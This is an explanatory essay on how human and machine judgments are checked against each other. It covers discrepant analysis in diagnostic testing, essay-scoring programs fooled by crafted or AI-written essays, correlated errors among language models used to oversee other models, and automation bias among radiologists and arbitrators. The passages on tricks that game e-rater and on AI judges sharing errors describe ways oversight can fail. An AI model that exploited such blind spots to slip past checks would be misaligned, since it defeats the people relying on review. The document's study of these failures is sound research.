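Medical laboratories have met the same problem when evaluating new tests for infections, which they often have to compare with an older test that is sometimes wrong. In *discrepant analysis*, they run both tests on every specimen, then use a third test only where the first two disagree. They correct the results accordingly and calculate the new test's accuracy from the corrected figures.

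*Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, advises against this. Its worked example has 220 specimens, 51 of them from people with the condition, and a third test that is always right.

| Results of the first two tests | Specimens | Retested? | New test actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | No | 1 |
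| New positive, old negative | 5 | Yes | 0 |
| New negative, old positive | 4 | Yes | 1 |
| Both negative | 171 | No | 6 |

The retests reveal one mistake by the new test, so it seems to be right on 219 of 220 specimens. It was actually wrong on eight, but the old test made the same mistake on the other seven, so nobody retested them. The old test was wrong on 15 specimens in all. If the errors were independent, the two tests would be wrong on the same specimen only about 0.5 times on average. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.62 between their errors.

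In discrepant analysis, agreement can only go up, because a retest can move a specimen from disagreement to agreement but never the other way. The FDA points out that even replacing the third test with a coin flip would raise agreement. In this example, nine coin flips would raise it from 95.9% to about 98% on average. Szafran's random numbers show the same effect in essay scoring. They looked nearly as reliable as trained raters once the outlying scores were gone.

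The defenders of discrepant analysis had a reasonable argument, however. In the 1990s, new tests that detected the genetic material of chlamydia could find infections that the older method, growing the bacteria in cell culture, had missed. Laboratories that treated the culture result as the truth would count these infections as false positives. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) concluded that discrepant analysis gave only a small bias in specificity, generally less than relying on culture did. The sensitivity estimates from discrepant analysis were less reliable and depended critically on whether culture gave even rare false positives.

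The FDA's figures give a similar picture:

| | True value | Treating the old test as the truth | After retesting only the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 86.3% | 90.9% | 97.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

Retesting the disagreements makes the estimate of specificity more accurate but the estimate of sensitivity much less accurate. In screening, the procedure would give a fair estimate of how many healthy women the machine recalls but would greatly overstate how many cancers it finds.

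*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* shows how large the effect can be in a real study. The new test and the comparison test disagreed on 3 of 58 results for one respiratory bacterium, giving the new test a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. After the researchers resolved the disagreements with another test, both figures rose to 100%. Some of this improvement may be real, but the retests alone cannot show how much.

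The third test also needs to be independent of the first two. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods* reviewed studies in which researchers settled disagreements using the same basic technology as the new test. The reviewers expected this to favour the new test. It generally did when only the new test had found a pathogen, but when only the standard method had found one, the retest more often supported the standard method. Shared technology therefore doesn't fully explain the retest results, but it still makes them weak evidence about which test is better. Similarly, when an essay adjudicator has had the same training as the first rater, their agreement against the program may only reflect a shared habit.

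Some laboratories now retest disputed results without using the retests to recalculate accuracy. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports further tests on its discrepant results but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. Organisations that review disputed scores or mammograms can do the same. Correcting the disputed cases is worthwhile, and in the FDA's example it would give nine people the right result. But an organisation cannot calculate the machine's accuracy from these corrections, because that would assume every undisputed result is right. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, and says that at least some of the agreed cases need checking too.

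Another reason to distrust a falling disagreement rate is that the rate can drop when a smaller share of the people tested have the condition. In the FDA's example, the two tests disagree on 4.1% of 220 specimens. If the study had included four times as many people without the condition, the rate would have been 2.5%, with no change in how either test performs on people with or without it. A screening programme's dispute rate could therefore fall when it starts inviting lower-risk women, even if its readers perform no differently.

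### Essays that fool the program but not the rater

Disagreement reveals errors best when a person uses information that the machine ignores. For example, in the ETS study *AI-generated Essays* (2024), e-rater overrated AI-generated GRE essays, sometimes by a wide margin. Human raters gave 32% of one language model's essays a 1, while e-rater gave 44% of the same model's essays a 4. The study describes the essays as having almost flawless language but shallow content.

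Hao attributes the gap to e-rater's training on essays by people. Good language usually went with good writing overall in those essays, but it often doesn't in essays by language models. The human raters also judged the argument and the evidence, as their scoring guide required, so their errors on the language models' essays were much less likely to match e-rater's.

The study treats the human scores as more accurate, so it can't show whether the raters were also somewhat too generous. Still, a gap this large would send many of the essays to another reader. Under the GRE's check-score rule, that extra reading would add little protection, because the first human score would have been final anyway. Human judgment matters far more when the machine's score would otherwise be final, as it can be under confidence routing.

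The example also shows that the correlation between two readers' errors can change even if neither reader does. E-rater agreed well with people on the essays it was built for, and then candidates gained access to AI writing tools. Hao thinks the problem mainly affects unsupervised assignments, since a supervised test can keep these tools out. Hao also wants scoring systems to identify AI-generated essays before scoring them, which the study found they can do with high accuracy. This would reduce the need for a human to notice the problem, but the detectors would have to keep up with new models.

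For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS invited writing specialists, linguists, testing experts and software experts to write essays that would trick the e-rater program into scoring them too high or too low. According to the NCTE summary, human readers were within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater was within one point of the readers on only 65%. If a difference of more than one point sent an essay to another reader, about a third of these essays would have been sent.

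E-rater was more likely to score the essays too high than too low. It gave a 6, the top score, to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs and to others that used key phrases from the question but agreed with its claim instead of analysing it. The essays it underrated had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Such essays are easy for a person to recognise, and the study concluded that ETS should not use e-rater without human scorers.

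However, these contestants were trying to fool only the program, so the contest is close to a best case for human review. A candidate who wants a high GRE score under the check-score rule has to impress the human rater as well, and will look for tricks that work on both. One such trick could be to use memorised phrases that make an essay sound learned. The 65% agreement rate also doesn't show how many tricks failed and how many fooled both the program and the human raters.

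Once ETS knew about these tricks, it could look for them directly. In a later summary of the contest, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions of e-rater flag such essays. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that produces incoherent essays with features that raise machine scores. In 2018, ETS researchers reported a warning function that identifies the program's essays. Disagreement with human raters is still useful for finding new tricks that no one has written a flag for yet.

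### When the second reader is another AI model

Organisations increasingly use one language model to check another, since a second model costs much less than a person. This only helps if the second model makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

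Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from separate companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. In the first set, this happened in 40% of the cases where both were wrong. The disagreement gives a reviewer a chance to catch the error, but only if the reviewer looks for the right answer instead of choosing between the models' two answers.

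Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap differently. They took the rate at which two models agree, subtracted the rate expected by chance, given only their accuracy, and divided the result by its largest possible value. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, the readers agree in 91% of cases and would agree in 82% by chance, so the measure is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. For yes-or-no answers and equal error rates, it always equals *r*. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

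Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the trend does not arise simply because good models fail only on the hardest questions. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

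Kim and colleagues also studied models that judge free-text answers without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers explain that shared errors produce such results because a judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake, and marks down a better model for being right where the judge is wrong.

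Both studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, but later work is consistent with their findings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from other studies with different questions. If two yes-or-no readers were each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, they would disagree on only about a fifth of the first reader's errors. At a correlation of 0.2, they would disagree on nearly three quarters.

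*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a person reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, wrong answers would go unreviewed on at most 1.6% of the questions. Correlated errors therefore harmed voting more than they would harm a review of disagreements. But the review would take a lot of work, because a single dissenting model would trigger it.

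None of these figures measures how often a model and a person make the same mistake, which is what matters when a human is the other reader. There is less evidence on this. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research which found that image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those of people. If this also holds for other tasks, human readers will become less useful as a check on models as models are trained on more data, even if the readers stay as accurate as they are now.

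An organisation that has to use a second model may do better with one that is less accurate but makes different mistakes. Suppose the first model is wrong in 10% of cases. One candidate for the second model is also wrong in 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.77 with the first model's. The other candidate is wrong in 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. With the more accurate candidate, the two models would agree on a wrong score in 7.9% of cases and disagree in 4.1%, which would go to a person. With the less accurate one, they would agree on a wrong score in 3.2% but send 23.6% to a person, nearly six times as many. If reviewers decided every dispute correctly, the less accurate model would be the better choice. It would lose this advantage if reviewers got more than about a quarter of the disputes wrong.

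## What reviewers see first and how far it pulls their judgment

A reviewer adds information to a dispute by judging the item independently, which is harder after seeing the earlier judgments. Programmes differ in what they show reviewers. In countries where two people read every mammogram, for example, the second reader may or may not see the first reader's decision, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

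Anchoring on a displayed score is easier to undo than the automation bias that can occur when a machine marks nothing. An anchored rater has read the essay and could reconsider the score. But if a machine fails to mark a tumour, a radiologist may never look at that part of the image, and so would have no judgment of it to reconsider.

### Measuring the pull

Studies of advice express the pull of a displayed score as a *weight on advice*:

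weight on advice = (final judgment − own judgment) / (advice − own judgment).

Suppose a rater gives an essay a 4, then learns that the scoring program gave it a 2 and settles on 3.5. The rater has moved half a point of the two-point gap, so the weight is (3.5 − 4)/(2 − 4), or 0.25. A rater who ignored the program would have a weight of 0, and one who adopted its score would have a weight of 1. A rater who instead raised the score to 4.5 would have a weight of −0.25.

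The measure works badly when the advice is close to the rater's own judgment. If the program had given the essay a 3.5 and scores came in half-point steps, the rater could only keep the 4 or adopt the program's score. The formula also requires a judgment made before the advice. Reviewers who see the program's score from the start never record one, so researchers have to compare groups. If raters who see no score give the essay a 4 on average, and raters who see a 2 give it 3.6, the average weight is 0.2.

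The weight on advice also doesn't show why someone changed their judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave their reasons for changing a mammogram's rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious the image looks, after seeing an AI's assessment. The reasons were divided fairly evenly among overlooked findings that the AI had drawn attention to, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and unclear reasons. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who looks again and confirms an overlooked finding may have the same weight on advice as one who defers to the AI without checking the image.

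### A wrong mark from a machine or from a colleague

People may follow a displayed score because it came from a machine or simply because they saw it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the first possibility on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a provisional mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8; in the lenient version, one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an algorithm had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

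The table shows how far their marks were from the fair one, on average.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Error when a "colleague" gave the 5 | Error when an "AI" gave the 5 | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For the harsh mark, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, a difference of 0.30 after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties. The raw averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for the harsh mark. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

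Under both labels, teachers were better at raising a mark that was too low than at lowering one that was too high, so lenient marks left larger errors than harsh ones. The AI label reduced this difference from about 0.55 points to 0.23.

The experiment measures only how much more teachers deferred to an AI than to a colleague, not the full pull of a displayed mark, because every teacher saw a 5. Suppose that teachers who saw no mark would all have given the harsh exercise an 8. The displayed 5 would then have pulled marks down by 1.38 of a possible 3 points under the colleague label and 1.58 under the AI label, which gives the displayed mark weights of about 0.46 and 0.53. Most of the pull under the AI label would therefore be unrelated to AI. But some teachers would probably have strayed from the fair mark even without seeing the 5, so the true weights could be lower.

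Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers what they thought of the grader that had given the 5. Perceived ability statistically accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap because the researchers tested each perception separately. The teachers also answered only after they had entered their marks. The explanation does not fit easily with the finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions. The evidence for a difference between the labels is much stronger than the evidence for the reason behind it.

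The effect was larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of these comparisons are uncertain. It occurred even though the teachers were generally sceptical of AI grading. Their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, and several wrote that an AI could not take account of a student's illness or family circumstances. An organisation therefore cannot assume that reviewers who say they distrust the machine will correct its scores.

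The task was also unusually easy to check, because a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers, which an essay reviewer can't do. Even so, the average error was more than a point. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and time pressure could make people rely more on the machine or think more independently.

### When the second marker can see the first mark

Examiners faced this problem long before scoring programs existed. The second marker sees the first mark on the script in *seen* double marking, but not in *blind* double marking. The colleague condition in the Greek experiment resembles seen marking, and the errors that remained in that condition suggest that a human mark can also strongly anchor a reviewer's judgment.

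Whether this matters depends on what the programme does with the second mark. Suppose two markers are equally accurate and make independent errors, with an average squared error of 1 each. The second marker sees the first mark and moves toward it with weight *k*. If the programme averages the two marks, the first marker's judgment makes up (1 + *k*)/2 of the result and the second marker's makes up (1 − *k*)/2, so the average squared error is (1 + *k*²)/2. If the second mark replaces the first, the average squared error is (1 − *k*)² + *k*².

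| Weight on the first mark | Gap between the marks, relative to blind marking | Squared error if the programme averages both marks | Squared error if the second mark replaces the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blind) | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the programme averages the marks, any pull makes the result worse, because the first marker's error enters the average twice, once through each mark. When the second mark is final, a moderate pull makes the result better, because the second marker does the averaging that the programme doesn't. At a weight of 0.5, the result is exactly as good as the average of two blind marks.

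In both cases the marks look more consistent than the markers are. If the second marker gives the first mark a weight of 0.5, the gap between their marks halves. An exam board that reported this as a sign of quality would be measuring the second marker's willingness to go along with the first. Szafran's university gave the same false impression by discarding outlying scores. Seen marking does so without discarding any scores, and the second marker's independent opinion can't be recovered afterwards.

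### When the machine marks nothing

In breast screening, the AI's most dangerous output may be an image it leaves unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from Britain's public NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpret 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes. They read first without AI, then with a commercial AI system at least six weeks later. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had marked as suspicious.

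On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers found to 5 or 6. With AI, the readers also made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) on these cases, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the missed lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

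That may be part of the explanation, but the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. The rate may have fallen more around the tumours than it did on average. Alternatively, some readers may have looked at a tumour, had doubts and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. The missing mark would then have acted like a displayed score of zero, and the problem would be closer to anchoring than to a shortened search.

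The results for healthy women fit this second explanation. When the AI had wrongly marked an image, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they recalled fewer healthy women than they had without AI. Fixations on these images were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* assigns the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract assigns them to the false alarms.) AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the 10 readers marked something for recall without the AI, and two did with it. Perhaps a score of 35% reassured readers who were already worried. If so, the AI made readers less inclined to recall women in both groups, so they missed more cancers but raised fewer false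 alarms.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The readers had little experience with AI, the study used only one company's product, and everyone read without AI first, so the order of the sessions may have contributed. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, which is weak evidence of how often such cases occur in an ordinary clinic.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) gives a more favourable picture of the same behaviour. Radiologists in this experiment detected cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the study describes as a more efficient search. The two experiments' results can both be true because, if the AI marks most cancers, looking mainly at the areas it marks saves time and improves overall accuracy but makes unmarked cancers easier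 to miss.

According to AuntMinnie, the researchers want developers to prioritize reducing the number of cancers the AI fails to mark, since readers may dismiss false marks, but without increasing the number of marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. Lowering the score at which the system marks a region would usually add marks, so developers may need a more accurate system to meet both aims.

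### Experience and explanations

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested how radiologists respond when an AI suggests the wrong BI-RADS category. The 27 radiologists first rated 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of them with incorrect suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
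|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an organisation that checked its reviewers only on such cases would not learn which of them could catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The inexperienced ones were much more likely than the others to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

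The radiologists believed an AI system had made the suggestions, but none had, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. The experiment therefore measures their response to supposed AI advice, not their use of a working product. It also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so the difference includes both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. And few clinics would keep a system that was wrong 30% of the time. The direction of the effect is less in doubt. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of 10 studies.

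One proposed remedy is to add explanations to the AI's recommendations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports on a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Despite the headline, explanations made the AI's errors less persuasive. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with an AI's recommendations, and then with both the recommendations and heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing which parts of the image influenced the AI most. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category.

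| When the radiologist saw the wrong recommendation | Followed it without heatmaps | Followed it with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before making a judgment | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After making a correct judgment | 33.9% | 17.2% |

A heatmap helps the radiologist check the AI's recommendation. If the AI flags an image as suspicious but the colour sits on normal tissue, the radiologist has some reason to doubt the recommendation. But the heatmaps always came last, so the radiologists might have become warier through practice. With only six readers from one hospital, the exact size of the improvement is unreliable.

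Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. The review also found that people could rely too much on an AI when its explanations were very reassuring or time was short. An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can compare it with the item.

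The similarity between the table's two rows is just as relevant to the design of reviews. In Pesapane's experiment, the radiologists had already reached the correct answer and still abandoned it about a third of the time. Organisations often ask people to form their own view before seeing the machine's in order to protect their judgment, but doing so did not fully protect it here. Judging first did leave a record of the correct answer, which an organisation could use instead of the revised one.

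### The case for following the machine

A reviewer can be right to give weight to the machine's score. If the reviewer's average squared error is *H*, the machine's is *M* and their errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the machine a weight of *H*/(*H* + *M*). That weight is 0.5 when the two are equally accurate and 0.8 when the machine's squared error is a quarter of the reviewer's. In the second case, a reviewer who moved only halfway toward the machine's score would be giving it too little weight. A large weight on advice is evidence of bias only when the reviewer had good reason to know better, as the Greek teachers did with the correct answers in front of them.

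When the decision is whether to recall a woman, the effect of deferring to the machine also depends on whether the human or the machine is more accurate at the stage where the deference occurs. Simulations based on about 149,000 screening visits in Victoria, Australia, illustrate this. There, two readers assess each case independently, and an arbitrator sees both decisions. The researchers used real output from an AI system and assumed that people who disagreed with it would switch to its answer in some share of cases, whether or not it was right.

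The average single reader had a sensitivity of 66.3% and a specificity of 95.6%, while the AI had 75.0% and 96.0%. If a lone reader deferred to the AI in half of all disagreements, the result would on average be halfway between the two, with a sensitivity of about 70.7% and a slightly better specificity than the reader's own. In this setting, automation bias would improve screening because the AI is more accurate than the average reader.

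When the AI replaced the second reader and a person arbitrated, deferring to the AI lowered sensitivity. Without deference, sensitivity was 82.3%, compared with 79.8% for the existing all-human system. The arbitrators were far more sensitive than the AI on the disputed cases, so each deferral reduced that advantage. If they always deferred, the AI would in effect make every decision, and sensitivity would fall to 75.0%. At a rate of deference *d*, sensitivity would be roughly 82.3 − 7.3*d*, which drops below 79.8% when *d* passes about one third. This is close to the simulations' estimate of roughly 30%.

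The design can therefore tolerate much automation bias before it becomes worse than what it replaced. However, the researchers chose the rates of deference rather than observing arbitrators at work. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists gave up a correct judgment for a wrong recommendation at about the highest rate the design can tolerate, though that figure covers only the AI's errors and comes from a very different set of cases.

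Even when it is rational for a reviewer to follow the machine, doing so makes poor use of the reviewer. An organisation that trusts the machine can give its score more weight in a formula, at no cost and equally for everyone. But it cannot recover a reviewer's independent opinion from a ruling that already includes the machine's. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which combining the separate judgments of one facial examiner and an algorithm produced perfect accuracy. An examiner who had already seen the algorithm's answer would probably add less.

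The strategy is limited because a formula cannot take into account why a reviewer distrusts a particular score. If a reviewer notices that the program has penalised an essay for quoting the reading passage, the reviewer should reject the machine's score rather than give it a fixed weight. But the reviewer may need to see that score, and perhaps the machine's explanation, to notice the error. One solution is to have the reviewer record a judgment first, then show the machine's output and require a reason for any change.

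### What carries over to disputed cases

Most of these experiments tested people making a first judgment with a machine's help. A reviewer comes in after the machine and human scores have disagreed, which changes the situation in several ways.

An unmarked image mainly affects the first reader. If the radiologist flags a cancer that the AI missed, the arbitrator knows where to look, so the missing mark can't cut short the search there, though it could still lead the arbitrator to dismiss the finding. But a radiologist who sees the unmarked image before judging may miss the cancer too, and then there is no disagreement to arbitrate. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, a typical reader working alone would have sent about 10 of the AI's 14 missed cancers to arbitration, while one who had seen the AI's output would have sent 5 or 6. Both the reader and the AI would have missed the rest.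 Hiding the AI's output from the first reader may therefore do more good than hiding it from the arbitrator.

Anchoring carries over more directly, though a reviewer often sees two scores instead of one. Suppose one reviewer would give an essay a 4 and another would give it a 2, and both see that the human rater gave it a 4 and the program gave it a 2. If each reviewer puts a weight of 0.25 on each displayed score and 0.5 on their own, they will give 3.5 and 2.5. Both move toward the middle, regardless of which score was right. An organisation that saw only the final scores could not tell these compromises from careful adjudication.

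An experiment by Kokje and colleagues comes closest to the review of disagreements. Its 86 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their own. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The results below are converted to 1,000 pairs.

| | AI wrong (75 pairs) | AI right (925 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
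| Participant agreed at first, so no advice appeared | 19 agreed errors | 827 correct |
| Participant disagreed and kept their answer | 47 correct | 40 errors |
| Participant disagreed and switched to the AI's answer | 9 errors | 58 correct |

By these figures, participants overturned 84% of the AI's wrong calls and 41% of its right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. They ended with 68 errors, compared with 75 for the AI alone and 117 for their own first answers. In over a quarter of those 68 errors, they and the AI had agreed from the start.

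Participants shared more of the AI's mistakes when they saw its answer only after a dispute than when they saw it from the start. Those who saw the answer alongside every pair ended up sharing its mistake on about 21 pairs in 1,000, compared with 28 for those who saw it only after a dispute. This was mostly because no dispute prompted a second look when a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. The dispute-only group made up for this by accepting more of the AI's correct answers, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

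The experiment also shows why an AI's overall accuracy is a bad guide for reviewers. The AI was wrong on only 7.5% of all pairs, but on 36% of the disputed ones. A reviewer who trusted it based on its overall accuracy would defer far too often, because the easy cases that keep its error rate low seldom come up for review. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists a similar false impression with the 10 correct suggestions at the start.

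Kokje's participants were laypeople defending their own answers, which may explain why they rejected 41% of the AI's correct answers. They also felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. A reviewer from outside the dispute has no earlier answer to protect, so they might reject fewer of the machine's correct calls but accept more of its wrong ones. The order of the earlier readings could also matter, as could knowing which came from a machine. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* randomly varied both for second readers.

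Hiding the scores removes most of these influences, but a reviewer who receives only disputed cases still knows that the scores for each one differed, and may suspect a hidden fault in an ordinary essay. Mixing in some undisputed cases would remove this clue. It would also let the organisation find some of the cases where the human and machine agreed on a wrong score, though it would require more readings.

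## How arbitrators rule on the machine's calls in breast screening

Breast screening offers unusually direct evidence of how trained reviewers rule when a machine and a colleague disagree. The arbitrators are specialists making a familiar kind of decision, and later diagnoses at least partly show which calls were right.

### Double reading and the two NHS rules

In double reading, two people examine each mammogram, and each decides whether the woman should come back for more tests. British screening services follow one of two main rules. Some arbitrate only when one reader would recall the woman and the other would not. Others arbitrate every recall, even when both readers agree. Of the five services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, three used the narrower rule and two the broader one.

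The broader rule also lets arbitrators remove false alarms that both readers raised, which discrepancy-triggered review does not. A unit in Plymouth adopted a version of it to reduce its recalls. *Arbitration of prevalent round recalls* (Omidiji, Toth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unit had been recalling 12.4% of women at their first screen, when the national standard was below 10%. After it began discussing almost all of these recalls at a meeting, the rate fell to 8.4%.

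Arbitrators are usually senior readers. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) recommends that they have more than two years' experience in breast screening, read over 5,000 films a year and work regularly in the clinics that examine recalled women. It also recommends "decision making skills with good specificity", so services that follow it choose arbitrators partly for their ability to clear healthy women.

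### How arbitrators rule when both readers are human

An arbitrator who rejects most of an AI's flags may just be treating them like any other disputed flag. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) covers 5,635 arbitrations over two screening rounds at a service in the English Midlands. The arbitrators recalled 27% of the women, and 8.4% of those recalled had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*, readers at a Dublin centre disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screens. Three to five radiologists met to review the disputed cases and recalled 40% of them.

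Arbitrators also disagree with one another. In *Arbitration of round masses* (Wharton, Taylor and Cooke, 2013), six pairs ruled on the same 36 cases. One pair recalled 39% of them and another recalled 81%. All six pairs agreed on only a third of the cases.

Few services check what happens to the women their arbitrators clear, but *Does arbitration work?* (Williams, Deane and colleagues, 2021) followed 829 such women. By the next screening round, 13 had been diagnosed with cancer in the breast the readers had disagreed about. When the unit reviewed the earlier images, it classed one of these cancers as having shown minimal signs. Most of the decisions to clear a woman were therefore right, though this is partly because so few disputed cases are cancers.

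### What happened when AI replaced the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 50,000 women from two London services, one for each arbitration rule. Google's AI system could not process about 9% of the cases, including those of women with implants. After a few other exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

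In the human arm of the study, the researchers used the decisions the two original readers had made years earlier. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. They used each service's own rule to select cases for arbitration, which gave 3,449 cases in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated all 8,732 cases.

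Before seeing anyone's opinion, the arbitrators looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous round. They then saw the earlier readers' notes and, in the AI arm, the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not the AI's level of confidence. They knew which flags came from the AI, so the study shows how arbitrators treat an AI's flags in practice, but not how much their rulings reflect their opinion of the AI rather than of the image.

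A woman counted as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within 39 months of the mammogram. This includes cancers found at the original screening, interval cancers, and *next-round cancers*, which readers found when the woman returned three years later. After arbitration, the AI arm had a sensitivity of 49.2% and a specificity of 96.8%, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% in the human arm. The AI arm was therefore *noninferior*, meaning it was not worse by more than a preset margin of five percentage points. Both sensitivities are low because the long follow-up includes many cancers that the original readers did not find.

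The final results were similar, but the cases the arbitrators received differed greatly. In the table, "before" means at least one reader, human or AI, had flagged the woman, and "after" means she was still recalled once arbitration was complete.

| | Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
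| Interval cancers | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women | 44,879 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 473 of the 723 women with cancer and the human arm 403. Arbitration reduced these totals to 356 and 347, cutting the AI arm's lead from 70 women to nine.

### Three quarters of the early warnings dismissed

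The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, or 73.8%. They also overruled 93 of its roughly 437 correct recalls, or about 21%. Those 93 were 13 screen-detected cancers, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. The difference between the two rates suggests that the arbitrators can tell the AI's correct recalls from its false ones fairly well.

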